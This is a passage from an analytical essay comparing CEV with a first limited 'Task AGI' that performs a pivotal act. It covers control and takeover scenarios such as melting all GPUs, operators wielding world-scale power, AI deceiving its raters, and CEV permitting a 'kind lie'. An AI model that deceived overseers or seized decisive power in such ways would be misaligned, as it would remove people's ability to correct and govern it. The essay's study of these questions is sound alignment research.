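A successor may normally bind later ones. If it maximises a fixed utility function, it has a reason to preserve the whole function, including clauses that nobody meant to be permanent. Its designers would have to do extra work to make any part open to revision. A power to stop the system could be harder to preserve, because an AI that obeyed a stop command only out of indifference wouldn't give up anything to pass that power on to its successors.

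Making the result permanent protects people from later mistakes, but it also prevents them from correcting early ones. Suppose the extrapolated people write ten rights and have a 95 per cent chance of getting each one correct. The permanent list then has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one error. If later generations can amend the list, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly abolishing something vital, the chance of this happening within fifty generations is about 39 per cent. These probabilities are similar, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. That favours permanence only for a very short list of prohibitions on things like torture, where a single lapse could be catastrophic and a mistaken ban would probably do little harm.

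For everything else, the successor could require two consecutive generations to agree before a right is abolished. If the generations' mistakes were independent, the chance of a wrongful abolition within fifty generations would fall to about 0.5%. A right that everyone came to regard as a mistake would last only one generation longer than under a simple vote.

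## Should a limited AI come first?

If the first superintelligence had to follow CEV, its makers would need to define volition, keep the goal intact as the AI improved itself, choose an interim policy and build a working veto, probably with rivals close behind. Yudkowsky later gave up on starting with CEV. In his newer proposal, a limited AI first takes one decisive action that ends the immediate danger from AI, and people may attempt CEV afterwards.

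### Why CEV became the second project

The limited AI is a "Task AGI", an artificial general intelligence with abilities as broad as a person's that it uses only for jobs people assign. Under Arbital's proposal, the first one would carry out a relatively simple "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from destroying the world with AI. CEV is then one proposal for what people can agree in advance to try next.

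Arbital gives three reasons for not starting with CEV. The mission is open-ended, so the AI can never finish it and stop, as it could after building a particular machine. The goal is also recursive, and its terms are so value-laden that programmers may be unable to write them down. They might first need an AI that does what they know they mean, which they could then tell to carry out CEV. But that AI would also be too complicated to specify by hand, so they would have to teach it. CEV would then depend on an AI that understands instructions, which would depend on a system for learning goals. If each of these three layers had an 80 per cent chance of working given that the ones below it worked, the chance of all three working would be only about half.

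Arbital allows that CEV might be a good first target in one case, if it turned out to be formally simpler than it looks and AGI was unusually far off. If AGI is twenty years away or less, the article recommends a Task AGI.

MIRI had worked out a similar plan by 2017, starting from a good future and reasoning backwards. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted it in the comments on *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which Yudkowsky published in 2022. Put into chronological order and shortened, the plan is:

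1. Researchers steer the field towards AI designs that people can understand and align.
2. A careful project with a lead over its rivals builds an aligned AGI with the fewest capabilities that will do the job.
3. The project uses it to develop technology that ends the "acute risk period", in which somebody could destroy the world with AI.
4. During a stable period, people improve their knowledge and judgement and learn how to align fully autonomous AI.
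5. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about.

Bensinger expects people to build something vaguely like CEV eventually, probably as the main goal of the stable period, so large-scale action comes before extrapolation. He would also delay self-modification, because he thinks it is much harder to guarantee anything about an AI that is willing and able to modify itself. The 2004 essay let the initial dynamic improve itself early on, whereas Bensinger thinks the first AI should modify itself as little as possible.

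This order seems to avoid the original circularity, in which the AI needs a good goal before it can find one. People can choose the first AI's task using the judgement they already have, since they don't need their values extrapolated to know that they want to live.

### Theory first or tasks first

Mitchell Porter, another commenter, was surprised by the plan because he had thought CEV was still the core of MIRI's strategy. He wanted researchers to "figure out the theory of how to implement CEV before AGI even arises" and spread that theory widely, so that whoever built the first AGI would already know what to do with it.

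Bensinger replied by distinguishing two levels of alignment. "Strawberry alignment" means being able to use an AGI safely for a task such as putting two strawberries on a plate that match cell for cell, though not molecule for molecule. "CEV alignment" means being able to use one safely to carry out something like CEV. He thought strawberry alignment was vastly easier, and about as hard as the alignment needed to end the acute risk period. Getting CEV right might take decades of working with real AGIs, and he thought AGI was more likely to be something like 8 or 25 years away than 100. He could imagine endorsing Porter's order if he were confident that AGI was more than 200 years away.

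Porter also expected AGI very soon, but he called the need for decades of experience "just a guess". He considered June Ku's MetaEthical AI an extremely promising start that nobody seemed to be refining. He thought AI could help finish the theory, because language models were close to contributing to discussions like theirs. Bensinger agreed that AI could speed up the work, but only if people had already aligned it well enough to trust its answers. An unaligned AI producing plausible arguments about CEV didn't make him more hopeful.

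Language models have improved a lot since 2022, which helps Porter's case more than Bensinger's. But Porter's order requires someone to check the theory an AI proposes, and mistakes about what people would want are hard to detect. It is easier to check a proof about how a definition behaves than to check that the definition is the right one. AI might therefore speed up the mathematics of CEV long before it helps settle which definition to use.

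Yudkowsky joined the discussion to say that a first attempt had no room for "luxury targets like CEV". He expected even strawberry alignment to be too hard for the people who would be trying it. *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons for pessimism, sets a similarly low standard, a significant chance that anyone survives. It still treats alignment as possible, and says that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On that view, having more time to learn would be very valuable.

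### Is a limited task really easier?

Vanessa Kosoy questioned the assumption that both sides shared. She argued that an agent's utility function is a natural concept that probably has a fairly short mathematical description. But "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is "not a natural concept", because the AI has to know a lot about what people value to tell which side effects are undesirable. John Wentworth, another commenter, agreed that limiting an AI's impact seems to require a lot of information about values.

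If they are right, the circularity returns, because the task needs an account of what matters to people, which the extrapolation was supposed to provide. But the account could be much less complete. An AI that makes strawberries has to know that people mind fires and poisonous waste, but not how they would want to live in a thousand years.

Yudkowsky replied to Kosoy that nobody would need CEV if humans had a utility function and knew what it was. Researchers would have to teach an AI what people want in extreme situations using only data from safe, ordinary ones, and a dangerously intelligent AI could deceive the people rating its answers. He considered teaching an AI what people want far harder than training it to accept correction.

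Kosoy thought the problem was hard but manageable. In her approach, the AI treats people as programs that were running before it was switched on, and looks for those programs' utility functions. Taking people apart later wouldn't change which programs had been running. This works like a dated snapshot, but a program's utility function presumably reflects the person's present values, so the programmers would still have to define the idealisations or argue that they weren't needed.

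Bensinger suggested limiting what the AI thinks about instead of defining undesirable side effects. The AI might consider only structures smaller than 10 micrometres, or only the contents of a particular five cubic feet of space. Wentworth objected that an AI working very hard on one small volume could still affect everything around it. A machine building nanotechnology inside a one-metre cube might release as much heat as a nuclear weapon.

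In response, Bensinger added the conditions that the AI should be only slightly more intelligent than people and should want to build the specific machine they had asked for. People could put the cube in Antarctica, or perhaps on the Moon, and watch for waste. The heat and waste would still be dangerous, but the AI wouldn't have designed them to escape notice, because it wouldn't be thinking about the people watching. He had a hunch that the ability to restrict an AI's thoughts in this way would get people more than 80 per cent of the way to saving the world, but he admitted that he didn't know what research would produce that ability.

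Bensinger thought that a CEV only 95 per cent correct posed a far larger risk of a future full of suffering than an equally flawed limited AI, because the limited AI wouldn't be modelling people. Kosoy agreed that even a tiny risk of this kind was terrible, but doubted that the risk was large. Wentworth pointed out that "95 per cent correct" is ambiguous. If the AI's estimate of every outcome's value is within 5 per cent, the outcome it chooses should be nearly as good as the best one. At worst, it would underrate the best outcome and overrate another, losing a little under 10 per cent of the value. But if its estimates are accurate for 95 per cent of outcomes and much too high for the rest, it will probably choose one of the rest, because those look best.

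An invented example shows how much depends on relative difficulty. Suppose *q* is the chance of getting CEV right with the first AGI, and *t* is the chance that a Task AGI ends the acute risk period. Let *m* be the chance that the people in control then misuse their power or lose it, and *c* the chance that they otherwise get CEV right in the end. Putting the task first is better if

*t*(1 − *m*)*c* > *q*.

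With *t* = 0.3, *m* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.6, the left side is 0.144. If *q* is 0.05, the task should come first unless *m* is above about 0.72. But if Kosoy is right and CEV is no harder than the task, *q* is also 0.3, and CEV should come first even if the operators are perfectly trustworthy, because the left side is at most 0.18. The formula counts only complete success, so people who mainly want to avoid extinction would rate the task more highly.

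### Who decides for everyone else?

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. He says that he wouldn't actually do this. He uses the example because it shows how powerful the act has to be and because, like the act he has in mind, it is far outside what politics would accept. He expects that for three months to two years after the first AGI, only a few groups will have one. One of them would have to act before too many others could.

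Porter objected that this amounts to designing an AI that can take over the world without killing anyone, and deciding afterwards how best to use the power. People who could stop everyone else from building AGI would be a kind of world government. They would be tempted to use their AI for other purposes, and a ban on GPUs wouldn't last, because people can build computers in other ways. CEV was supposed to settle what a world government should do, but under this plan the government would exist before CEV had settled that.

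Bensinger answered that "taking over the world" brings to mind the wrong examples, such as conquerors who take limited land and wealth from others. He argued that a pivotal act would prevent everyone's death, and that there would be more than enough resources for everybody, whoever carried out the act. The operators also needn't impose their own values, because the plan is to hand the long-term decision to something like CEV. They could spend years debating with the rest of the world whether CEV was a good idea and which version to use. He accepted that the plan had serious risks and moral hazards, but had heard no plausible alternative.

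He added that going straight to CEV also takes hold of the world's "steering wheel", with less time to choose a direction. That is a good reply to anyone who objects only to unilateral action, but a weaker one to Porter's worry about temptation. A project that launches CEV gives up its power once the AI is running, while the operators of a Task AGI keep theirs for years. Bensinger thought that waiting three extra years was less dangerous than running CEV with no experience of working AGIs. He also noted that a successful task only gives people "the option of waiting", and they could still run CEV soon afterwards if it proved easy. But the operators would decide when to stop waiting, and they might find reasons to keep waiting.

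The delay also changes whose volition the AI extrapolates. If the stable period lasts thirty years, the people alive at the end will have spent some or all of their lives under the operators' rules. A snapshot of humanity from before the pivotal act would leave out everyone born since. The operators could influence the result without changing the definition of CEV, for example through what schools teach about the pivotal act.

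An agreement made beforehand would limit their discretion. Arbital compares people who disagree about morality to two scientists. Millikan thinks an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it weighs 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure or with a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹. They could still agree to let an AI apply probability theory and a preference for simple explanations. Similarly, people who disagree about the future might agree on CEV, and according to Arbital, this is easier before the AI has produced an answer. It suggests setting up commitments and checks early, so that whoever is in charge later still works on CEV.

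So agreement should come first, then the task, then extrapolation. But a reader commenting on the Arbital article doubts that people would agree even on the method. Some might want to give everyone alive equal weight, while others might want to include past or future people, or to weight people by their present influence. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and the project needs their cooperation. After a successful pivotal act, the operators would have the most influence to lose, and perhaps nobody else could make them keep their promise.

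### Letting people do the reflecting

In the stable period, people could also do the reflecting themselves. Bensinger compares the period to the "long reflection" proposed by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, in which humanity makes itself safe, then takes its time to work out what it wants before doing anything irreversible. People actually learn more, argue and grow up together, so nobody has to predict the result. They can also object along the way, whereas modelled people's objections can't affect the real world until the AI acts on their answer.

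Bensinger thinks that Ord and MacAskill allow far too much time. He believes that with fast-running emulations (working copies of human minds on computers), people could complete the reflection in a few years without making it less thorough. A longer stable period is also harder to maintain. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 99.5 per cent chance of lasting five years, but only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand. Porter's doubts about whether any group could keep AGI under control are an even stronger objection to a reflection that lasts for centuries.

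A real reflection also happens only once, so people can't compare different orders of arguments as an extrapolating AI can. If they ended up like Armstrong 7, they might never learn that another order would have led them to a different result. An AI could run extrapolations during the reflection to warn people about such results and leave the decision to them. As advice, these extrapolations could be less accurate than the ones an AI would need to choose a successor by itself.

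If AI development were halted, people would be acting before even a limited AGI existed. MIRI later argued publicly for shutting development down. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* explains that this case depends on alignment being very hard. If it is, people must stop or probably die, but if it is easier, they should mainly work on alignment. In the 2022 discussion, Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky's view that someone needed an AGI because no act within human power would remove the danger. A halt that governments could enforce would be such an act. It would give people the time that a pivotal act is meant to provide, without anyone having to trust a Task AGI or its owners.

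However, Bensinger's route to CEV involves decades of experience with AGIs, which a complete halt would prevent. A halt fits better with Porter's order, in which researchers finish the theory first. If ending the danger permanently requires a Task AGI, a halt only postpones the choice between the two orders, though people might be better prepared to make it later.

As a compromise between the two camps, the same post suggests slowing AI development while working hard on alignment. Suppose the theory of CEV needs twenty more years and AGI is eight years away at the present pace. Developers would have to slow to 40 per cent of that pace for the theory to be ready in time. If the theory depends on studying more capable systems, slowing their development would delay the theory too, so the pace would have to be even lower. Finishing the theory first might then be impossible at any pace.

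### Starting from minimum standards or practical goals

A Task AGI and CEV are both extreme targets for AI safety, and some writers want neither. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* rejects the standard of an AI that people would trust with arbitrary power. It also rejects the strawberry standard, on which success means getting one powerful capability with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. It doesn't count handing civilisation to a trusted superintelligence as one of the benefits of AI. On this view, people could use advanced AI without ever needing an AI to extrapolate their volition.

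*Position* proposes a fixed minimum called a floor. The AI's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, and it must stay accurate, honest and lawful. If it can't satisfy all these constraints, it can refuse. Developers would first train the AI to respect the floor, then adapt it to different cultures and values within those limits. For example, it could give different career advice to people who care more about independence and people who care more about family, but it wouldn't help either group bribe an official.

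The paper contrasts this with CEV. Developers can already test for accuracy and competence, which extrapolation needs anyway. But CEV does not guarantee honesty. An AI following it might conclude that idealised people would approve of a kind lie, such as exaggerating a treatment's chances so that a patient keeps taking it. It would then tell the lie, while an AI with the floor would not. The paper describes its floor as "a fragment of CEV's preconditions" combined with a refusal to let extrapolated wishes override the constraints.

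By Yudkowsky's standard, that refusal could be irreversible, since people's extrapolated volition couldn't remove the constraints even if removing them was right. The paper softens this by asking developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected people challenge it. Living people could therefore change the floor even though their extrapolated selves couldn't. This is safer than CEV if extrapolations are often wrong, but it gives more weight to whoever is good at getting rules changed today. The floor also doesn't specify what a superintelligence should aim for. The paper claims that almost any set of goals needs accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules to succeed, and this includes some very bad ones.

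*Positive Alignment* starts from practical goals instead. It argues that AI should support people's flourishing throughout its development and use, with many communities and institutions choosing what flourishing means for them. It calls CEV a historical precursor but doesn't assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint to extrapolate to. In this approach, action and learning alternate indefinitely, with no need for a final extrapolation before or after them.

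Such an AI helps to shape the people whose values it keeps learning. The paper addresses part of this problem by distinguishing guidance that users have agreed to from guidance that experts impose on them. But consent given at the start may not cover how a person changes over years of advice. The paper also calls for continual updates as social norms change and enough stability to resist people who try to corrupt the AI's values, which are hard to combine. Developers who follow it don't have to decide when the extrapolation is finished, but with every update they have to judge whether people's values have developed or the AI has distorted them.
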